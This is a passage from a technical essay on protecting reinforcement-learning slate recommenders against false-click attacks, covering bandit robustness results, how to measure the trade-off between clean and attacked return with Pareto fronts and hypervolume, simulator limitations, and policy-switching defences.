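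The short runs help explain why CascadeRAC did so badly. Even if every visitor examined all ten items, each item would get only about 800 observations, and CascadeRAC's busiest copy would receive half of them. With Xie and colleagues' confidence intervals, that copy could rule out an item only if its click rate appeared to be at least 0.56 below a competitor's. CascadeRAC would therefore have spent most of the run exploring. In Xie and colleagues' runs of a million visits or more, it had time to benefit from eliminating items.

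Golrezaei and colleagues saw a similar delay in simulations with two million visitors, about 20,000 of them fake and concentrated near the start. CascadeUCB at first lost fewer clicks than their two robust methods because it settled on a slate quickly. But that slate included two products the fake users were promoting, and the robust methods eventually overtook it.

M²UCB-V's experiments also support its theory less than they appear to. If 5% of 40,000 visits are false, the number of false visits, C, is 2,000, and the proof requires 20,000 observations of every item before normal learning starts. This adds up to about 10 million observations, but 40,000 slates of ten items can provide at most 400,000. The learner in the experiments must therefore have explored far less than the proof assumes, so its good performance without false clicks is an empirical result that the proof doesn't guarantee.

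### From one ranking to many users

If a defence lowers a slate agent's recommendation quality when there are no false clicks, part of that loss can come from how the defence uses its data. A platform might train several models on separate shares of its log so that false clicks reach only some of them, but each model would then have less honest data from which to estimate appeals and item values. Sharing honest data between models could reduce the loss, provided the false clicks did not spread with it.

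Like CascadeUCB, a slate agent that learns from its own slates can get stuck undervaluing a good item because of false data. The agent may need to explore deliberately to detect the error, which makes some users' slates worse.

Cascading bandits avoid much of the difficulty of personalisation because all visitors share the same click probabilities. The same slate is therefore best for everyone, whether the data are honest or falsified, and honest clicks can eventually outweigh a limited number of false ones. A slate agent has much less evidence about each kind of user. A thousand false clicks are only 0.1% of a million clicks, but if an attacker aims them at 100 users with 165 clicks each, they make up about 6% of those users' histories.

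The bandit results also do not cover planning or attacks on a trained agent. A wrong click rate in a bandit affects only the slates chosen with it, whereas errors in SlateQ's item values can spread from one user state to another through its updates. After training, further false clicks cannot affect a bandit that has learned the correct click rates and stopped updating them, but they can still mislead a slate agent with perfect item values by giving it a false user state.

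## Measuring the trade-off and choosing a policy

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report both clean and attacked return for a slate agent trained to resist false user states. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021) called the defence of such recommenders an open question. For defences, *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) described only the attack detector by Cao and colleagues and general work on learning from corrupted data. A platform would therefore have to measure how much protection reduces recommendation quality on its own agent. Most of the methods it needs already exist in work on simulated robots and on recommenders that balance other aims.

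### Drawing the curve

The goal is a plot of clean return against attacked return, with one point for each way of training the agent. For a slate agent, the procedure could be:

1. Define the attack: how many clicks the attacker can add or replace, where in the history, and how long they stay there. Every agent must face the same perturbation set.
2. Train agents at several robustness weights, or with several floors on worst-case return, and use several random seeds for each setting. Include a weight of zero, and tune that agent as carefully as the others.
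3. Measure clean return over whole sessions, for users who were not in the training data.
4. Attack each finished agent separately with random false clicks, with substitutions chosen by gradients, and with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against that agent. Then measure the most harmful attack again on fresh sessions.
5. Average each setting over its seeds, plot the averages with their spread, and drop the dominated settings, meaning those that another setting matches or beats on both returns and beats on at least one.
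6. Repeat for other budgets and other models of user behaviour.

The second measurement in step 4 corrects the bias that comes from reporting the lowest of many noisy averages. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024, a different team from Liu, Kuang and Wang) trained 108 attackers against each defence on simulated robots and reported the strongest. One of their Hopper agents had a return under attack that varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 723, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 100. Even if all 108 attackers were equally strong, the lowest of their averages would be about 260 points too low by chance.

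The procedure takes a lot of compute. Six weights and five seeds give 30 agents, and training three attackers for each agent adds 90 runs per budget.

### Hypervolume

To compare two training methods, one has to compare two sets of points. Hypervolume reduces each set to one number. Gutowski, Chhel and colleagues (2026), in *Top-k Pareto Bandits*, define it for slates with any number of objectives. With two returns, it is an area. Choose a reference point (r₁, r₂) that is no better than any policy on either return. Each policy then spans a rectangle from the reference point to its own point, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once:

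HV = area of the union of [r₁, clean return] × [r₂, attacked return]

Of the four imaginary policies from the start, W had returns of 100 and 20, and X had 80 and 60. With the reference point at zero, X covers an area of 80 × 60 = 4,800 and W adds a strip of 20 × 20 = 400, for a total of 5,200. Y and Z add nothing, because their rectangles lie inside X's.

The result depends on the reference point, so two methods can be compared only if they use the same one. W contributes 8% of the area here, but it would contribute 25% if the reference point had a clean return of 60. Random slates are a natural choice for a recommender because a false state doesn't change their return. With that reference point, an agent that did worse than random under attack would add no area.

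The standard definition also leaves out mixtures of policies. A platform that chose between W and X at random for each session could reach any point on the straight line between them, or do better, because no attacker can hurt either policy more than that policy's strongest attacker does. Counting these mixtures would add a triangle of area 400 and bring the total to 5,600.

### How a false front arises

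Weak attackers flatter some agents more than others, so they can change the order of the points as well as their height. The ATLA agent that scored 5,359 on Ant without an attack and 3,765 under attack is an example. Liu and colleagues attacked it with PA-AD, a newer method in which one component picks a harmful action and another searches for a false state that triggers it. The table compares ATLA with PA-ATLA, a version trained against PA-AD:

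| Ant agent | Clean return | Under the older learned attacker | Under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Under the older attacker, ATLA and PA-ATLA appear to be on a Pareto front, since ATLA's clean return is 110 points lower but its return under attack is 71 points higher. When the attacker is PA-AD, PA-ATLA is better on both returns.

Testing at a single budget is also misleading. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, tested four kinds of agent on HalfCheetah with four attacks at several budgets. The next table gives the lowest discounted return, averaged over four training seeds:

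| Budget ε | Ordinary | SA-Reg | ATLA | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 421.5 | 349.4 | 345.7 | 331.4 |
| 0.05 | 336.7 | 348.8 | 313.1 | 324.8 |
| 0.10 | 168.0 | 348.0 | 243.7 | 322.6 |
| 0.15 | 100.3 | 339.7 | 173.8 | 300.9 |
| 0.20 | 22.3 | 337.8 | 86.6 | 287.0 |

The ordinary agent and the SA-Reg agent form the Pareto front at every attack budget, but the better choice between them depends on the budget. Compared with the ordinary agent, SA-Reg lowers clean return by 72 points at every budget and raises return under attack by 12 points at ε = 0.05 and 316 points at ε = 0.20. The break-even attack share, above which SA-Reg has the higher average return, therefore falls from 86% of episodes to 19%.

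Random variation between training runs can also distort the curve. Liu and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and reported the median one. Under the PA-AD attack on Walker2d, the median WocaR agent earned a reward of 2,722 and the best earned 4,239. A researcher who plotted the best run at each setting would get a curve that an ordinary training run rarely reaches.

Measurement error can even produce a front where none exists. If 20 agents have the same true returns and the errors in the two measurements are independent, an average of 3.6 agents will look undominated, and their points will slope downwards like a real trade-off. The procedure therefore averages over seeds before dropping any settings. Retesting the remaining settings on new users would expose most of the false fronts that averaging misses.

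### The shape of the budget

The usual budget in control tasks allows the same shift ε in every coordinate of the state, but that shift can be harmless in one coordinate and disastrous in another. Chen and colleagues took an ordinary Hopper agent, which had a return of 3,548 without errors, and added a constant error to one coordinate at a time. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle gave a return of 3,584, while the same error in its angular velocity reduced the return to 415. The right limit for each coordinate also depends on the robot's current state, since a robot about to fall is more sensitive to errors than a stable one.

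Chen and colleagues therefore give each coordinate its own limit, which they recompute in every state. The designer names a tolerable loss of return, β, and the method looks for the largest set of false states that costs no more than β. Finding this set exactly is infeasible, so they approximate the loss near the current state. The limit for coordinate i is then

rᵢ = (κ − |gᵢ|) / Mᵢ

Here gᵢ is the rate at which a small shift in coordinate i changes the expected return, and Mᵢ is a conservative estimate of how much the loss accelerates as the shift grows. The constant κ increases with β. More sensitive coordinates get tighter limits.

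The tests covered 48 combinations of robot, agent and tolerance (β). The worst of four attacks lowered the reward by no more than β in 77% of them, and by no more than 1.25β in 85%. A few failures were large. On Walker2d, for example, an SA-Reg agent with a tolerance of 40 lost 128 in reward. The method has so far been used only to test finished agents, and its effect on training is unknown.

Sets of this kind should not define the attack in a trade-off curve, because each agent gets its own set. A robust agent would face a larger attack than a fragile one, and both would lose about β. The sets are useful instead for measuring how large an attack a trained agent can withstand. A platform could then check whether a realistic number of false clicks stays within that limit.

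The attack budget for a slate agent should match the changes an attacker can make. False clicks can't change a user's age, but one click may shift many coordinates of the user state together. Chen and colleagues limit each coordinate separately and leave such links for later work. Tan and colleagues found that the last item in a history had far more influence than the first, so an attacker who can replace any two clicks is more dangerous than one who can replace only two old ones.

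Users also differ in the length of their histories. Two false clicks make up a fifth of a ten-item history but about 1% of a 165-item history. Reporting both returns separately for short and long histories would show which users get better recommendations because of the protection and which get worse ones.

### What a simulated curve can show

A platform can hardly attack its own users, so it will mostly measure attacked return on simulated users. The simulator needs a choice model, which will be wrong to some degree. Ie and colleagues tested how much such errors affect SlateQ.

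The simulated users have 200 units of time per session. Each item takes 4 units, but a good item gives some of that time back. Users choose by topic and discover an item's quality only after consuming it. Of the 20 topics, 14 are mostly poor and 6 mostly good, so a recommender can prolong sessions by steering users towards the good ones.

SlateQ normally assumes that users compare all the items on a slate at once. In the test, they instead followed a cascade model, reading from the top with attention falling by 35% at each place. SlateQ kept its original assumption in training and in building slates. The table gives average return per session over 5,000 simulated users:

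| Recommender | Choice model correct | Choice model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random slates | 159.2 | 159.9 |
| Myopic, top-k | 166.3 | 163.6 |
| SlateQ, top-k slates | 169.0 | 167.5 |
| SlateQ, exact best slates | 174.6 | 167.6 |

SlateQ still beat the myopic recommender, which Ie and colleagues present as evidence of robustness. But its best version's gain over random slates halved, from 15.4 to 7.7, and the advantage of exact slates over top-k slates fell from 5.6 to 0.1. Part of the drop may come from the new users, who pay little attention to lower positions, so there is less to gain from a good slate. Ie and colleagues do not report a version of SlateQ trained with the cascade model, which would have separated this effect from that of training with the wrong choice model.

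A 3% difference in clean return between two policies on a trade-off curve can depend entirely on the choice model. If the simulator and the agent share a model, the agent that exploits it most will look best. When that is the unprotected agent, the simulator overstates the clean return lost to protection. On the two-slot platform, raising the disliked item's appeal from 1 to 4 increased the clean return lost to hedging from 10% to 40%, so an error in one simulated appeal can shift the whole curve. Drawing the curve under several plausible choice models would show which conclusions hold across them.

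Estimates of attacked return are probably less reliable than estimates of clean return. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) argues that a user model predicts best for policies similar to those that produced its data. An agent under attack shows people slates that no sensible recommender would have chosen, so the log contains little data on them. The same paper considers overestimating a policy less serious than underestimating it, because an overestimated policy goes on to a live test that corrects the error. A live test without an attack can correct an inflated estimate of clean return but not of attacked return, so the platform would discover the second error only during a real attack.

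*Sim2Act* (2026) warns that policies trained in a learned simulator can become unreliable where the simulator's errors affect decisions that are sensitive to them. For a top-k slate, those are the many cases where the items on either side of the cutoff have nearly equal scores.

*PsyBer-Agent* (2026), a simulated user based on psychology, remained robust when 10% to 20% of its observed history was noise, but its performance declined at 30%. It also performed worse over longer horizons and in unfamiliar domains. In a test of false clicks, the simulated user should keep the genuine history, and only the recommender should receive the falsified one. Otherwise the attack also changes the simulated user's tastes, and the experiment no longer isolates the effect on the recommender.

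### Fronts for other pairs of aims

Researchers have measured Pareto fronts for recommenders between goals such as clicks and variety. These studies show how well the procedure works in practice, but they do not measure adversarial robustness.

Ben Allal's master's thesis, *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Slate Recommendation Using Reinforcement Learning*, uses PGMORL to train slate agents in SARDINE, a simulator whose users get bored when they see too much of one topic. One reward is the number of clicks, and the other is the average difference between the items on a slate. PGMORL keeps a population of agents with different weights on the two rewards, predicts which combinations of agent and weights would extend the Pareto front most, and trains those further.

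The tests used slates of 3, 10 and 20 items, catalogues of 100 to 1,682 items, five seeds and 500 test users. The resulting Pareto fronts ranged from varied slates with few clicks to repetitive slates with many clicks. PGMORL's policies dominated single-objective agents when the catalogue was small, but the fronts were less even for large catalogues. With a catalogue of 100 items and slates of ten, PGMORL took 2.5 hours to train and used up to 61 GB of GPU memory, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 hours and 7 to 11 GB for the other learning agents.

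The thesis also shows how much a simulated front can depend on convenient assumptions. The agents received the simulator's own item embeddings, and they did not reliably beat random slates when given embeddings learned from click data instead. Ben Allal had planned to use Deffayet and colleagues' latent-space method, but it collected few clicks despite extensive tuning, so the final system used a simpler top-k method.

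Pinterest has tested points from a front on real users. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, describe an agent that does not choose items. An existing model predicts several responses to each candidate, and the agent sets the weights of two of them for each request: saving a Pin, and seeing related Pins. It has seven options for each weight, or 49 combinations. A single network with two outputs estimates the chance of each response, and the system picks the combination with the highest

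α · Q(related Pins) + (1 − α) · Q(saves)

Because α enters only when the system serves a request, Pinterest can move along the front by changing a setting, without retraining. Zhou and colleagues tried 25 values of α on a week of logs in which the weights had been random. They counted only requests where the random choice happened to match the policy's choice, dropped the dominated policies, and gave three of the rest a two-week live test with 1% of traffic each. The changes relative to the existing system were:

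| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related Pins, predicted | Related Pins, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

Predictions from the logs ranked the three policies correctly. Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between predicted and live results, but three points in the same order usually give a high correlation, even though the predicted values can still be wrong. The live gain in related Pins at α = 0.24 was a quarter of the predicted gain. In a second test, which used different values of α for different groups, the predicted change in saves for one group was a 3.12% rise, but saves fell by 1.42% in the live test.

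Li and Tuzhilin (2024), in *Deep Pareto Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, improved three conflicting goals at once in a live test on Alibaba's video platform. That is possible only if the previous system was below the Pareto front, so a platform's current recommender can be a poor baseline for measuring how much protection against attacks reduces recommendation quality.

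A serving-time weight would let a platform increase its protection during an attack. The platform could learn an ordinary value and a worst-case value for each slate and vary the weight between them. Pinterest's version is simple because its discount factor is zero, so it ignores later visits. In a slate agent that plans ahead, each item's value depends on the policy used for the rest of the session. Changing the weight would change that policy and make the learned values out of date. The agent would need values that take the weight as an input, or a separate set of values for each setting.

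### Switching between policies

Liu and colleagues keep several complete policies and learn which one to use. With W and X from the earlier example, a platform that always knew whether an attack was under way could earn 100 on honest data and 60 under attack, which neither policy does alone. Their method, PROTECTED, does not need to detect the attack. It has a training stage and a deployment stage:

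1. Train a first policy.
2. Search for a new policy and an attacker together, such that the new policy beats the best existing policy by as much as possible under that attacker. The attacker's aim is to expose a gap in the set, so it need not be the strongest one.
3. Add the new policy and repeat step 2 until the improvement is small or the set is large enough.
4. In deployment, give every policy an equal weight, and draw one at random for each episode in proportion to the weights.
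5. After the episode, divide the observed return by the probability of having drawn that policy. Raise the policy's weight exponentially with the result, rescale the weights to sum to 1, and draw again.

Steps 4 and 5 are EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that treats each policy as one option. Dividing by the probability compensates for unlikely policies being tried less often.

The guarantee concerns regret, here the return lost compared with the best single policy for the whole sequence of attacks. If each step has a reward between 0 and 1, an episode has H steps, and the set has K policies, the average regret over T episodes is at most

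2H√(K ln K / T) + G

G is the most by which a policy outside the set could beat the best policy in it under any attacker. The first term shrinks slowly. With five policies, it is still 20% of the largest possible return after 800 episodes, and it takes about 12,900 episodes to fall to 5%.

Liu and colleagues also prove that G cannot always be small. In one family of problems with two states and two actions, any set with fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least 0.25. They also prove that no algorithm can efficiently match the best of all possible policies under every attack. Their example for that result uses an attacker who can make the agent confuse states with very different rewards and transitions, much like an attacker who can swap users with opposite tastes.

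The results on simulated robots were much better than these limits suggest. Each cell gives the clean return and then the lowest return under four attacks, using five policies:

| Task | WocaR | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

PROTECTED had higher returns of both kinds in all four tasks, though only slightly on Hopper. In the experiments that tracked its weights, it settled on the best policy within 800 episodes. On Ant, its average return was also higher than that of two fixed defences when the attacker kept switching on and off.

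Switching between policies explains only part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues let the same bandit choose among ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR agents, the lowest return on Ant was 3,246, only slightly above WocaR's 3,164. Most of the improvement came from training each policy to handle attacks that the others handled poorly. Under the PA-AD attack, three policies did nearly as well as five on every task except Hopper, where they earned 8% less. Training took about twice as long as for earlier methods.

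### Is recommender feedback fast enough?

A large platform may record 12,900 sessions in minutes, so the delay in its data is a bigger problem than the number of sessions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a deployed video recommender whose training data arrive up to 24 hours late and whose rewards cover the next 4 to 10 hours. Weights based on such data would be about a day behind. They could respond to a campaign lasting weeks, but an attack lasting an afternoon would be over before the weights changed. For short attacks, a platform would do better to choose one policy from the front in advance, based on the share of sessions it expects to be attacked or a minimum return under attack.

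The trade-off is harder to measure when the reward is delayed. ByteDance's reward counts repeat purchases within 14 days, so the true result of a slate is not known for two weeks. A predicted repurchase rate would be available immediately, but a prediction based on the falsified history could be wrong in the same way as the slate.

A bandit that pools all users may also fail to protect a minority under attack. Suppose 1% of sessions on the two-slot platform are attacked. The personalised policy's average return falls only from 7.43 to 7.39, so the bandit will correctly choose it over the hedge, which earns 6.67, even though the attacked users get only 3.00. Separate weights for each user would protect them in principle, but after 100 sessions with five policies, the first term of the guarantee is still 57% of the largest possible return. A possible compromise is to share weights within groups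 of similar accounts. Pinterest already sets α by how active users are, and a platform could instead group accounts by their risk of attack.

The most serious problem is that false clicks can corrupt the reward as well as the user state. A simulated robot that falls over loses reward whatever its sensors report, and Liu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the agent observes its real return. On the two-slot platform, an attacker could make a type 2 user look like type 1 by clicking item x from that user's account. The personalised policy would respond with x and z, the attacker would click x again, and the log would record a success. The bandit would then shift weight towards the policy that was serving the real user badly. Payments and subscription renewals are harder to fake than clicks, but they are rarer and arrive later, so the bandit would switch policies even more slowly if it relied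 on them.
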